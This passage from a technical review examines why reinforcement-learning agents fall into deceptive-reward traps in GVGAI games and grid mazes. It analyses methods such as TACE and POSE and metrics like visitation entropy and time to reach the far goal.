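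On level 3, A2C's score dropped sharply early in training. The videos suggest that the agent had learned to go for coins and tried to collect them all, without allowing for the wall that would close behind it. In the corridor, by contrast, the agent's return rises from about 0.5 to 1 even as it abandons the far goal, because exact gradient ascent in small steps never lowers its objective.

Bontrager and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of hierarchical understanding, since the agent has to choose every step separately while a person sees one choice between two paths. They suggest treating a whole path as a single action. The corridor shows why this should work. If entering it led straight to the reward of 6, the slope at the start would be +5 and the trap would disappear, so the missing hierarchy and the local optimum are two descriptions of the same problem here.

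### Invest

In Invest, the player picks up a few coins and can then hand points to three bankers. A banker takes the points, disappears and returns later with more. A game lasts 1,500 steps, according to Anderson (2020) in *General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems*.

| Banker | Takes | Returns | Delay in steps | Profit per 100 steps | Value at a discount of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
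| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 6.7 | +0.70 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 13.3 | +1.21 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 5.6 | −0.95 |

The best strategy is to invest with all three as often as possible. If walking took no time, this would bring a profit of about 380 points.

Untrained agents did fairly well because they bumped into all the bankers by accident. Training then taught them to avoid the immediate loss, and their scores fell. They stopped investing first with Blue, then with Red, and then with Green. Later they returned to Green, and by the end of all five runs they invested with Green alone.

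The agents gave up the bankers in order of repayment delay rather than payment size, since Red requires a larger payment than Blue. Discounting explains part of this. With a discount factor of 0.99, Blue's repayment is worth only about 4 points when the agent pays, so dropping Blue was correct under the agent's objective. Dropping Red was a mistake, because Red is the best of the three even after discounting.

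The mistake is a failure of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action earned a reward. A2C adds up the rewards of five steps and relies on the critic to estimate the rewards after that. The agent pays a banker within those five steps but is repaid long after them. Unless the critic has learned that a screen with a missing banker is worth more, a Red investment looks like a loss of 7 points. The untrained agent had used all three bankers, so exploration was not the initial problem. But once the agent avoided Red, it no longer collected the data that could have corrected the estimate.

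The agents also learned an odd routine of walking to the far right of the level after paying Green, waiting in a corner until the banker came back, and then returning to invest again. Some runs always used the top corner and others the bottom one. Waiting beside the banker would have earned more. Green returns after 30 steps, but A2C's score allows for at most 35 Green investments at a profit of 2 points each, so the investments were at least 43 steps apart on average.

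Bontrager and colleagues call this behaviour a superstition and compare it with B. F. Skinner's 1948 experiments, in which pigeons fed by an automatic mechanism developed elaborate movements that had no effect on the food. In their account, the agent happened to be in the corner when an early repayment arrived, and nothing later discouraged it from going there.

They also note that the walk takes about as long as Green's repayment, which suggests a more practical explanation. The screen shows that a banker is missing but not when it will return, so an agent that stands still has little information about how much time has passed. Walking lets the agent track time by its own position, and the critic can then predict the reward from that position. On this reading, the choice of corner is arbitrary, but the walk helps the agent time the repayment. The team suspected that a larger board might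 have let the agent learn the slower bankers too, though they did not try one. Adding a visible countdown would be another test. If agents then waited beside the banker, that would indicate that they had been walking to track time.

Despite this detour, A2C came second among the seven programs. Return42, a planner that judges positions using hand-designed rules, scored more than Green alone could provide. The other five planners scored below 18.

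### Flower

A flower starts as a seed worth 0 points and grows until it is worth 10. The player can pick it at any time, and a new seed starts to grow once the player steps away. The best strategy is to pick each flower as soon as it reaches 10.

A2C's score rose at first and then fell sharply. Early in training, the agent moved so inefficiently that flowers had time to grow before it reached them. Its score rose as it learned where they were. It then found a circuit through all the flowers, and as it completed the circuit faster, it picked them younger. Anderson describes the final score as far below its starting level.

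Picking flowers too early lowers the total score because a flower a third as old is worth less than a third as much. If a flower is worth 1 point after 10 steps and 10 points after 30, an agent that picks it every 10 steps gets 3 points over 30 steps, while an agent that waits gets 10. If the flower's value rose in proportion to its age, both agents would get the same total.

Exact gradient ascent would not make the agent steadily worse at its own objective, so either the updates were wrong, which is more likely, or the agent was maximising something other than the score. Picking a young flower immediately earns 1 point but destroys a plant that would soon have been worth 10. If the critic gives the same value to the screens before and after picking, the calculation misses that loss and gives picking an advantage of about +1. Bontrager and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the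 agent learned what flowers were worth while it was slow and did not account for how its own speed was changing their value.

Once the agent was racing around the circuit, a better critic might not have been enough to free it. Delaying by one or two steps gains almost nothing, because the flowers are still young when the agent arrives, and only a much longer wait would raise the reward noticeably. The fast circuit therefore behaves like a local optimum, even though the agent already visits every flower and doesn't need to explore new places.

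Reward clipping could also have caused the fall, but the results in Invest make this unlikely. Atari training setups commonly replace every reward with −1, 0 or +1 according to its sign, and this is the default in *Atari Wrappers* from Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library. Bontrager and colleagues used an Atari setup and do not mention whether they clipped rewards. With clipping, a flower worth 1 would count as much as one worth 10, so fast picking would be the correct solution to the task as trained. But in Invest, every investment would give −1 and later +1, a net loss after discounting, yet the agents kept investing with Green.

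The team suspected that several planners beat A2C in Flower only because, like the untrained agent, they were slow at collecting, rather than because they were patient.

### WaferThinMints

Each of the first nine mints the player eats earns 1 point. The tenth kills the player and subtracts 20 points. A green bar on the player's figure shows how full the player is, and a waiter wanders about dropping more mints at random, sometimes on the player's square. The best strategy is to leave mints alone at first, to avoid being full when the waiter blocks the way, and to eat nine near the end.

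A2C averaged −6.21, the lowest score of all seven programs. A fatal game ends at roughly −11, so the agent died in more than half of its games. Eating nothing would have scored 0. In the videos, the agent rushed to the room with the first mints, ate them, and then tried to avoid the rest until the waiter's mints trapped it. It may have judged the danger from its location or the number of mints on the board instead of the green bar.

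Bontrager and colleagues call this subverted generalisation because nine good experiences with mints lead the agent to learn a rule that fails on the tenth. Credit assignment is a less likely cause, since the penalty immediately follows the fatal mint. The agent was still improving when training stopped, though, so it may not have been trapped.

The waiter also makes the game harder for reasons unrelated to generalisation. In the 2018 version described by Anderson and colleagues, which had no waiter, both aStar and Return42 stopped at nine mints in all ten plays. With the waiter, their average scores were 1.92 and −2.66. The 2019 paper suggests that Return42 is vulnerable because it relies on rules learned during play, but the same program had avoided the tenth mint when there was no waiter dropping mints in its way.

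The agent fails to wait partly because of its objective. With a discount factor of 0.99, eating nine mints now and dying 200 steps later is worth about 6.3 points, while waiting 200 steps and then eating nine safely is worth only 1.2.

### How well the four types hold up

The four labels replaced an earlier scheme of three traps. Besides the greed trap, Anderson and colleagues had described a smoothness trap, which hides a good solution among bad ones, and a generality trap, which breaks a rule that usually holds. They put some games in two categories, listing Invest under greed and smoothness and DeceptiCoins under greed and generality. Such labels describe a game's design, but an agent may fail for some other reason.

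The agent's experience early in training is a better guide to the cause. On level 3 of DeceptiCoins, it seldom completed the better path, so more exploration should help. In Invest, it had already tried the better options but misestimated their value. Calculating returns over more steps or adding a memory of past investments would address that more directly than a bonus for visiting new places. Flower combines a faulty estimate with a local optimum. In WaferThinMints, the evidence doesn't show whether the cause is poor generalisation or too little training.

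Bontrager and colleagues did not run experiments that could settle these questions, such as changing one rule at a time. They tested one untuned learning algorithm on small levels and acknowledged that newer variants might solve the games. They call their settings defaults but report a constant learning rate of 0.007, whereas the code on Hugging Face starts at 0.0007 and lowers the rate during training. If 0.007 is not a misprint, large steps may have contributed to the failures, as they did in Chung and colleagues' two-action bandit.

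In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) later tested the language model GPT-4o-mini on all four games. It had no training on the games and received the rules and a text map at every step. It won 60 per cent of its games of DeceptiCoins, every game of Flower, and none of Invest or WaferThinMints. These win rates do not show whether the rewards misled it, because both paths in DeceptiCoins lead to a win and a player can win at Flower while picking every flower too early. The study also tested PPO and eight other language models, including the much newer Gemini 3 Flash, but only on six other games.

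## Grid mazes with a small near goal and a large far one

In grid mazes, reaching a goal gives the reward immediately and ends the episode, so a failed run has either settled on the near goal or found neither goal. This avoids a complication in Invest and Flower, where the agent visited the right places but still misjudged their value.

Guojian Wang and colleagues at Beihang University tested two remedies in such mazes, both of which measure the distance between paths. TACE (trajectory-constrained exploration), from their 2023 paper, pushes the agent away from stored paths that end at the near goal. POSE (policy optimization with soft self-generated guidance and diverse exploration), from their 2024 paper, trains a team of agents, pulling each towards its own past paths while keeping the agents apart from one another.

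### The TACE mazes

Wang and colleagues tested TACE on mazes of 50×50 and 70×70 squares. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, observes its coordinates and moves one square at a time. A near goal to the right of the start is worth 1 point, and a far goal in the top-right corner is worth 6. The episode ends when the agent reaches either goal, or after 160 steps in the smaller maze and 220 in the larger.

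The far goal is the better choice even after discounting. In the larger maze, the shortest route between opposite corners takes 138 moves. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, 6 points after 138 moves are worth 1.50 at the start, while the near goal can never be worth more than 1. The near goal could be worth more only if the route to the far goal took more than 178 moves.

*Q-Learning Lab* (2026) recommends this kind of check before explaining why an agent failed. In its small grid world, a pit close to the start is worth 5 points. The agent ended in a pit in all ten runs, although an exact calculation valued the best policy at 6.38 and going to a pit at about 4.0. The failure therefore came from too little exploration, not from the reward. The agent used Q-learning, which learns a table of action values instead of adjusting a policy directly, so the trap is not limited to policy-gradient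 methods.

An agent moving uniformly at random would almost never find the far goal. In the smaller maze, its chance of getting the required 98 squares from its start within 160 steps is less than one in a billion. Yet plain PPO reached the far goal at a rate of 0.27, probably because an untrained network does not choose moves uniformly. Its random initial parameters may make it favour moving up and right across much of the maze, so some runs head for the far corner from the beginning, and the outcome depends on the seed.

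### Maximum mean discrepancy

Both remedies need a number that expresses how different two paths are. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. For probability distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

$$\text{MMD}(p,q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F}\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[f(y)]\right).$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is a set of functions, and the formula uses the one whose average differs most between the two distributions. If $p$ and $q$ are the same, every function has the same average under both, so the distance is zero.

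Searching through all possible functions is impractical. A suitable choice of $\mathcal F$ reduces the search to a kernel $k(x,y)$, which scores the similarity of two points:

$$\text{MMD}^2(p,q) = S_{pp} + S_{qq} - 2S_{pq}.$$

$S_{pq}$ is the average of $k(x,y)$ when $x$ comes from $p$ and $y$ from $q$, and $S_{pp}$ and $S_{qq}$ are the averages for two independent points from the same distribution. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. A common choice for $k$ is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2h^2}$, where the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.

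For two paths that each consist of a single square, with a bandwidth $h$ of one square, MMD² is 0 if the squares coincide, 0.79 if they are one square apart, 1.98 at three squares and 2.00 at thirty. With this bandwidth, MMD² is therefore nearly the same for a path a few squares from the old one as for a path on the other side of the maze. A larger bandwidth extends the measure's range but makes neighbouring paths harder to tell apart.

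### Pushing the agent away from known paths

TACE builds on an earlier method called DIPG. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, wanted to give experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment, several good policies that differ in a meaningful way. DIPG trains policies one after another and adds a term for being different to the usual objective:

$$J_{\text{MMD}}(\theta) = J_{\text{PG}}(\theta) + \alpha \min_m \text{MMD}^2\left(p_\theta(\tau),\, q_m(\tau)\right).$$

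$J_{\text{PG}}$ is the ordinary policy-gradient objective, $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the distribution of trajectories under the current policy, and $q_m(\tau)$ is the distribution under the $m$-th earlier policy. The minimum selects the earlier policy most similar to the current one, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the whole term.

One of the test tasks for DIPG had a goal near the start and another further away. Most agents found the near one, but two policies trained one after the other with DIPG reached both goals between them. Together, ten ordinary PPO runs with different random starts also found the intended solutions to the test tasks, but this took more runs than DIPG.

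DIPG's kernel compares two trajectories step by step. If an agent waits ten steps and then takes the familiar path to the near goal, its trajectory looks new because the agent is in a different place at each step than before. TACE ignores the order of steps and compares the positions that two trajectories visit.

TACE also replaces the weighted sum with a constraint. Let $\mathcal M$ be the memory of stored near-goal paths and $\mathcal B$ the current batch of trajectories. For each state-action pair $x$, TACE takes the current trajectories that contain $x$, measures the MMD² from each to its closest stored path, and averages the results. Call this average $D(x,\mathcal M)$. The problem is then

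$$\max_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x,\mathcal M) \ge \delta \ \text{ for all } x \in \mathcal B.$$

In practice, TACE turns the constraint into an additional reward. The agent maximises $r(s,a) + \sigma R_i(s,a)$, where

$$R_i(s,a) = \min\{D(x,\mathcal M) - \delta,\ 0\}.$$

$R_i$ penalizes trajectories that stay too close to the stored paths and is zero for all others. A novelty bonus, by contrast, can keep changing which policy is best long after the agent has left the trap.

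The penalty can outweigh the near goal. Suppose the near goal is 30 steps away, the trajectory falls short of the required distance by 0.5, and $\sigma$ is 0.5, its starting value in the mazes. The discounted penalties add up to 6.5 points, while the near goal is worth only 0.74. But if the agent wandered in the same area until the 160-step limit, with the same shortfall, the penalties would total 20 points. An agent that cannot leave the area therefore still does best to end the episode at the near goal. The penalty helps only if the agent explores enough to find the parts of the maze that carry no penalty.

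A suitable value of $\delta$ would normally differ from task to task, so TACE rescales the distances in each batch to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and usually sets $\delta = 0.5$. The agent then has to be at least half a standard deviation further from the stored paths than its current average, so the threshold rises as the agent moves away. If the distances follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of them always fall short, even when the whole batch is far from the trap.

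The multiplier $\sigma$ has to reduce the penalty at that point. After each update, TACE multiplies $\sigma$ by 1.05 if any current trajectory is within a threshold $\epsilon$ of a stored path, and by 0.98 if all of them are at least $2\epsilon$ away. If the current trajectories lead to the same reward as the stored ones, it multiplies $\sigma$ by 1.2. Twenty such updates raise $\sigma$ from 0.5 to about 19. In the recorded training, $\sigma$ rose steeply at first, while the agent still reached the near goal, and fell after about 200 episodes.

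Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much an update can improve the objective, and use it to show that a large enough $\sigma$ guarantees any chosen improvement. The bound applies to the reward and penalty combined. An agent can raise that total just by leaving the stored paths, so the proof does not guarantee that the agent will find the far goal. The proof also requires a very large $\sigma$, so they use the simpler multiplication rule.

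### Trapped runs and lost runs

The TACE study reports each method's average reward and its success rate, which is the share of attempts that reached the far goal. If $f$ is the success rate and $n$ is the share of attempts that ended at the near goal, the average reward is $6f + n$. The two reported figures therefore indicate how the unsuccessful attempts ended.

PPO averaged 2.36 in the smaller maze with a success rate of 0.27. The far goal accounts for $0.27 \times 6 = 1.62$ points. The remaining 0.74 is almost exactly the 0.73 that PPO would have earned if every failure had ended at the near goal, which indicates that its failures were trapped there. NovelD, a method with a novelty bonus, averaged 4.50 with a success rate of 0.75. Since the far goal accounts for all of that average ($0.75 \times 6 = 4.50$), NovelD reached neither goal when it failed.

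| Method | 50×50: average reward | Far-goal rate | Failures (inferred) | 70×70: average reward | Far-goal rate | Failures (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACE with PPO | 6.00 | 1.00 | none | 6.00 | 1.00 | none |
| RIDE | 6.00 | 1.00 | none | 5.22 | 0.87 | lost |
| NovelD | 4.50 | 0.75 | lost | 2.25 | 0.38 | lost |
| Div-A2C | 4.18 | 0.64 | trapped | 3.00 | 0.40 | trapped |
| TACE without adaptive multiplier | 3.92 | 0.58 | trapped | 3.18 | 0.36 | figures inconsistent |
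| Noisy-A2C | 3.08 | 0.42 | trapped | 3.00 | 0.40 | trapped |
| DIPG | 3.08 | 0.42 | trapped | 1.61 | 0.20 | about half each |
| PPO | 2.36 | 0.27 | trapped | 2.64 | 0.34 | nearly all trapped |

RIDE, like NovelD, adds an intrinsic reward. Div-A2C encourages actions that differ from those of earlier policies, and Noisy-A2C adds random noise to the network's parameters.

Methods that only vary the agent's actions or parameters left their failed runs at the near goal. The two intrinsic rewards freed every run from it, but some runs then never found the far goal. In the larger maze, this made NovelD's average reward lower than PPO's, although NovelD reached the far goal slightly more often. A designer who looked only at average reward would conclude that the bonus had done harm, while looking only at the success rate would hide that NovelD's failed runs had already left the near goal and needed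 more time or better direction, rather than a reason to leave.

This classification is an inference, since Wang and colleagues do not report how often each method reached the near goal. It assumes that both figures cover the same episodes and that the average reward is undiscounted. Rounding can shift each inferred share by about 0.03. One row, for TACE without its adaptive multiplier in the larger maze, contradicts these assumptions. Its success rate of 0.36 allows an average reward of at most $0.36 \times 6 + 0.64 = 2.80$, but the reported average is 3.18. One of the two figures may be a misprint, or they may come from different stages of training.

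In the smaller maze, each run seems to have settled on one outcome and repeated it. If 3 of 11 PPO runs ended at the far goal and 8 at the near one, the success rate would be 0.27 and the average 2.36, exactly as reported. Div-A2C's figures match 7 of 11 runs ending at the far goal, and those of DIPG and Noisy-A2C match 5 of 12. The number of runs also seems to have varied between methods. The paper reports eleven seeds for its learning curves from the larger maze, but rates such as 0.42 and 0.75 cannot be shares of eleven runs.

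Researchers can avoid such reconstruction by recording where episodes end. *Reward Inflation* (2026) does this for Q-learning on an 8×8 grid of slippery ice, with a near goal worth 0.25 and a far goal worth 1. It classes a run as trapped if the final policy reaches the near goal more often than the far one in 1,000 test episodes. This rule does not completely separate trapped runs from lost ones, because a policy that reaches the near goal six times, the far goal four times and neither goal in the other 990 episodes would count as trapped.

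### How fair the comparison is

TACE's perfect score in both mazes is unlikely to be luck. If PPO succeeded in 3 of 11 runs and TACE in all 11, for example, two equally good methods would produce a split this uneven in TACE's favour only about once in 2,000 experiments. RIDE came much closer to TACE. It was also perfect in the smaller maze, and its rate of 0.87 in the larger one could reflect only one or two failures.

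But TACE starts with information that PPO, RIDE and NovelD lack. Its memory already contains paths to the near goal, and the rule that multiplies $\sigma$ by 1.2 treats the reward at the end of those paths as one to avoid. Someone must have identified the trap beforehand, from an earlier failed run or from human demonstrations. RIDE did nearly as well without this information.

A fair comparison with PPO should include the earlier run in TACE's compute. Two independent PPO runs would have a 0.47 probability of reaching the far goal at least once in the smaller maze and 0.56 in the larger. To be 90 per cent sure of at least one success, a researcher would need eight PPO runs in the smaller maze and six in the larger. TACE therefore saves several runs, which is useful but less striking than the difference between success rates of 1.00 and 0.27.

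Comparing the agent with earlier behaviour is not enough to free it from the trap. DIPG does this too, but it reached the far goal at rates of only 0.42 and 0.20 in the two mazes. In the larger maze, its MMD from the old paths grew about as large as TACE's, so an agent can become very different from a trapped one without finding anything better. The adaptive multiplier matters most, since without it TACE's success rate in the larger maze was 0.36, hardly above PPO's 0.34.

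A designer who knows that the near goal is a trap could set its reward to zero, and Wang and colleagues could have trained PPO this way as a simpler control. This would remove the deception but leave the reward sparse. Comparing the result with TACE would show how much the distance penalty helps the agent search, apart from helping it ignore the near goal. All the maze policies also used the same very small learning rate, 0.000018, which may not have suited every method equally.

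The study's robot tasks gave similar results. In one, a two-jointed arm earns 10 points for entering a nearby box and 60 for reaching a target. PPO never learned to reach the target, while TACE and RIDE did. In another, a simulated robot moves through a maze with goals worth 30, 60 and 90. Wang and colleagues combined TACE with a hierarchical method in which a high-level policy chooses among six movement skills learned in advance. The hierarchical method alone settled on the goal worth 30. With DIPG added, it reached the goal worth 60, and with TACE, the one worth 90.

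The three-goal maze also shows a drawback of repulsion. After escaping one trap, the agent may fall into another, because TACE can only avoid traps for which it has stored paths. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the agent must learn every inferior policy before it finds the best one. With three goals, that means up to three rounds of training, and a task with dozens of small rewards could require dozens of rounds.

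### A team that follows its own best paths

POSE trains several agents in separate copies of the task and needs no stored examples of a trap. Each agent keeps a memory of its best trajectories towards one goal or region, even if they earned no reward. A new trajectory replaces the worst one in the memory if it has a higher return, is shorter or ends closer to the goal.

Each round of training has two steps. In the first, agent $i$ tries to increase its return while staying near the trajectories in its own memory $\mathcal M^i$:

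$$\max_{\theta^i} J(\theta^i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\mu\in\mathcal M^i}\text{MMD}^2(\tau,\mu) \le \delta \ \text{ for every current trajectory } \tau.$$

This inequality is the reverse of TACE's. The distance again depends on positions, not actions, so the agent can return to a promising area without repeating every move. It may then go slightly further than before, store the improved trajectory and continue from there.

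By itself, this step would hold an agent at the near goal if its memory contained only paths to that goal. The second step counteracts this by increasing the distance between the $K$ agents in the team:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ \min_{j\neq i}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\text{MMD}\left(\tau,\bar\tau^{\,j}\right)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is a current trajectory of agent $i$, and $\bar\tau^{\,j}$ is a representative trajectory of agent $j$. The formula measures how far each agent is from its closest teammate. A limit on how much the action probabilities may change keeps this step from undoing the first. One agent can stay with the apple while the second step drives another elsewhere. The first step then helps the agent that moved build on whatever it finds.

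Wang and colleagues justify the pull by assuming that better trajectories always lie within some bounded distance of the stored ones. With a Gaussian kernel this is trivially true, since MMD² can never exceed 2. The assumption is useful only if the bound is small, meaning that the better trajectory resembles a stored one. When an agent's stored trajectories lead to the apple and the treasure is in another room, the better trajectory does not resemble them, so the team of agents has to provide the exploration that the pull cannot.

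In the apple-and-treasure maze, POSE learned to collect the treasure, while A2C, PPO, Div-A2C and self-imitation settled for the apple. Self-imitation trains the agent to repeat its own best episodes.

Eight runs are too few to establish that this maze is harder for PPO than the others. If PPO had the same success rate here as in the smaller TACE maze, 0.27, all eight runs would still fail about 8 per cent of the time.

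POSE also succeeded in two mazes with simulated robots, with results averaged over five runs. In the first, a swimming robot could earn 200 points at one goal or 500 at another. POSE reached a success rate close to 100 per cent in fewer than 200 rounds of training, while PPO and self-imitation often learned to collect only the smaller reward. Success rates were generally lower in the second maze, which used a four-legged ant that has more joints to control and can fall over.

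The evidence for POSE is harder to assess than that for TACE because the study presents learning curves without a table of final results. Readers therefore cannot use final results to calculate how many runs were trapped and how many were lost. However, Wang and colleagues used the best settings they found for each competing method, which makes the baselines stronger.

Part of POSE's advantage may come from using a team of agents, since $K$ agents gather $K$ times as much data in each round as a single PPO agent if each collects the same number of episodes. Distributed PPO, in which many parallel workers train one policy, also learned to reach the larger reward in the robot mazes, though more slowly and less reliably than POSE. A useful control would be to train $K$ separate agents with the attraction step but without the step that keeps them apart.

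The memory may help further if POSE ranked trajectories in the mazes by their distance to the goal. This ranking requires knowing where the goal is, so POSE would have had information that PPO lacked, and trajectories that approached the treasure without reaching it could have guided the agent directly.

### When to repel and when to attract

The right choice depends on where the stored paths lead. Wang and colleagues concede that if those paths lie on the way to the far goal, TACE may fail to use experience that would have helped the agent explore further. The MMD formula shows when this happens. Suppose the kernel counts only exact matches, and two paths of $L_1$ and $L_2$ different squares have $m$ squares in common. Then

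$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{L_1} + \frac{1}{L_2} - \frac{2m}{L_1L_2}.$$

If the stored path has 30 squares, a 100-square route to the far goal that shares the first 20 of them has an MMD² of 0.030, compared with 0.043 if it shared none. That is about 69 per cent of the maximum, so a shared beginning does little harm. But an agent that follows all 30 stored squares and then explores five more has an MMD² of 0.005, only 8 per cent of the value for an entirely separate 35-square path. TACE would penalise this short extension almost as heavily as a return to the trap.

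Repulsion therefore suits a maze whose far goal lies in a different direction. Attraction suits a task with stages, such as fetching a key, opening a door and then collecting a treasure. *Trajectory-Oriented Policy Optimization with Sparse Rewards* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) describes experiments on such a task in a 26×36 grid, where PPO often got no further than the key. The paper's method, TOPO, uses the same distance as TACE but penalises the agent for straying from demonstrations that lead towards the treasure. Reversing the sign of this penalty would have driven the agent away from the key. TOPO learned about as well as the best competing method that used demonstrations, and better than self-imitation.

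An algorithm that uses only its own past experience cannot determine whether the large reward lies just beyond the small one or on the other side of the maze, because the path to the small reward looks the same in both cases. TACE and TOPO rely on the designer to decide which case applies. POSE avoids part of the problem by attracting each agent to its own past behavior and repelling it from its teammates, but this requires training several agents.

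Human judgement can also determine which trajectories guide the agent. *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes LOPE, a method that attracts the agent to up to eight trajectories that an annotator prefers. In the maze experiment, the preferred trajectories were those in which the agent picked up the key, opened the door or entered the treasure room. The agent learned to reach the treasure only with this guidance. The researchers tested error rates of up to 30 per cent in the preferences, and LOPE worked best when there were no errors. These tasks had sparse rewards, not deceptive ones. A mistaken preference for a path to a near goal would be more harmful, because the guidance would reinforce the trap.

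No independent group appears to have repeated the TACE or POSE maze experiments, although Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *adaptive TrAjectory-Constrained Exploration strategy*, released code for TACE. Other researchers have continued to seek better ways to compare whole trajectories. Ma, Ma and Zhang, in *TNCOA*, argue that novelty measures based on single observations or straight-line distances miss what is new about a trajectory as a whole and usually ignore which actions changed the agent's surroundings. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependency-Aware Trajectory-Level Behavioural Metric for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure that accounts for how the steps depend on one another over time. TACE discards this information, so it treats a path and its reverse as identical.

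## Maps and measures of visited states

An agent that collects the near goal in every episode may be trapped, or it may need more time to find the far one. Its average reward is the same in both cases, so researchers also record which states it visits, how evenly it visits them, when it first reaches the far goal and how much each update changes where it goes.

### Reading the published maps

A visit-count map colours each square of a maze by how often the agent visited it. Wang and colleagues drew such maps for six methods in the apple-and-treasure maze. Visits by the PPO, A2C and self-imitation agents cluster near the apple. Div-A2C also visits regions away from the apple but misses the treasure. PPO with a count-based novelty bonus reaches the treasure after much travel through empty regions, while POSE reaches it with little.

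The bonus agent doesn't know where the treasure is, so it has to search empty rooms too. Wang and colleagues regard this extra travel as wasted computation, but only an agent that already knew the treasure's location could skip it.

The learning curves show that Div-A2C still settled for the apple, although its map alone might suggest that it had escaped. A map shows where an agent has been, including excursions from which it learned nothing.

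Wang and colleagues report that four competing methods visited only a small part of the 70×70 maze in the TACE study. They mapped six methods but do not say which four they mean. PPO, Div-A2C, Noisy-A2C and DIPG are most likely, since the other two, RIDE and NovelD, add novelty bonuses.

DIPG moved as far from the stored paths as TACE but usually missed the far goal, so a changed distribution of visits does not prove that an agent has escaped. If DIPG was one of the four, it only moved from one small region to another.

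### Coverage and entropy

Coverage is the share of states that the agent has visited at least once. Visitation entropy also takes account of how evenly it visits them. If $d(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$, the entropy is

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s).$$

Entropy $H$ is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. It is zero if the agent stays in one state and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of states, if the agent visits all states equally often. The quantity $e^H$ is easier to picture because it is the number of equally visited states that would give the same entropy.

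Suppose an agent in a room of 100 cells spends 90 per cent of its time evenly over 10 cells and 10 per cent evenly over the other 90. Its coverage is 100 per cent. Its entropy is

$$H = -0.9\ln 0.09 - 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{90} \approx 2.17 + 0.68 = 2.85,$$

which is equivalent to about 17 evenly used cells. The maximum would be 4.61.

Coverage cannot fall during training, because a cell stays covered after one visit, but entropy can. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives how one more step changes the entropy of the visits so far. A visit to a new state always raises it, while a repeat visit cannot raise it if that state's share of visits is already at least $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the current entropy. In the room, this threshold is about 0.058, so another step in one of the ten favourite cells, each with a share of 0.09, lowers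 the entropy.

Low coverage or entropy does not prove that an agent is trapped. In the 70×70 maze, an agent that takes a shortest route to the far corner visits 139 of 4,900 squares, or under 3 per cent. Both measures are informative while the agent is searching, but much less so once it has found the best route.

Some researchers remove the rewards to test exploration alone. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in DeepSea, a family of grid tasks. Its method, VBE, visited every state at all the sizes tested. A competing method, BDQN, did so at sizes 30 and 35 but not on larger grids, and two other bonus methods failed to cover the grid. This kind of test cannot show whether an agent would keep exploring once a nearby goal started to reward it.

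### One map, three histories

At least three histories could produce the visit counts in the 100-cell room. The agent may have spent a tenth of every episode outside its ten most-visited cells. It may have spent the first tenth of training in the other 90 cells and never returned to them. Or the map may pool ten runs, nine of which stayed in the ten cells while one explored the rest.

The agent is still exploring only in the first case. In the second, its current coverage is 10 per cent and its current entropy is 2.30, although the totals over training are much higher. In the third, the average does not describe any of the runs.

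Pooling visits across runs can hide a trap completely. If eight runs each settle on a different set of ten cells and visit them evenly, the combined map has the same entropy as a single run that visits all 80 cells evenly. Drawing separate maps for each seed and each stage of training, and another for the final policy with learning switched off, avoids this problem.

### Slow or stuck

The time to first reach the far goal is a more direct measure, but runs that never arrive have no such time. If three of eight runs arrive after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps and the other five never do, the mean over the successful runs is 200,000 steps, even though most runs never arrive. A fair summary has to count the other five runs as taking longer than the training budget.

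*VRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, uses a rate that helps to separate slow methods from stuck ones:

$$h_t = \frac{\text{cases first solved at attempt } t}{\text{cases still unsolved after attempt } t-1}.$$

The same formula works for training runs. Suppose 60 of 100 runs have reached the far goal after ten equal stretches of training. If about 9 per cent of the remaining runs reached it in each stretch, the method is slow, and roughly 24 more runs should reach it in the next ten. If all 60 reached it within the first three stretches and none has since, the other 40 are probably stuck.

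A falling rate is weaker evidence, because the quickest runs drop out of the count first, which would lower the rate even if no individual run were getting worse. Researchers can check whether a run is getting worse by freezing its policy at several points in training and testing how often it reaches the far goal. In the nine-cell corridor, for example, the rate can fall from once in 1,024 episodes to once in about 51,000 as the agent learns to stay out.

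These tests need many episodes. If a frozen policy never reaches the far goal in 1,000 episodes, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). That is about three times the untrained corridor agent's rate, so 1,000 episodes are too few to detect the decline.

Whether an agent stays stuck can also depend on the method. In one setting, *VRL-Bench* compared five schedules for showing an agent its past attempts. The best schedule recovered 33 initially failed cases, and all five together recovered 49. The other four therefore solved 16 cases that the best one did not, although the five together had five times as many attempts as any single schedule.

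### How far each update moves the agent

If an agent is trapped, successive policies should visit nearly the same states. The Wasserstein distance measures how much two policies' visits differ, as the smallest average distance visits must move to turn one distribution into the other. On a grid, shifting every visit by one square gives a distance of 1, and shifting them all by 30 squares gives 30.

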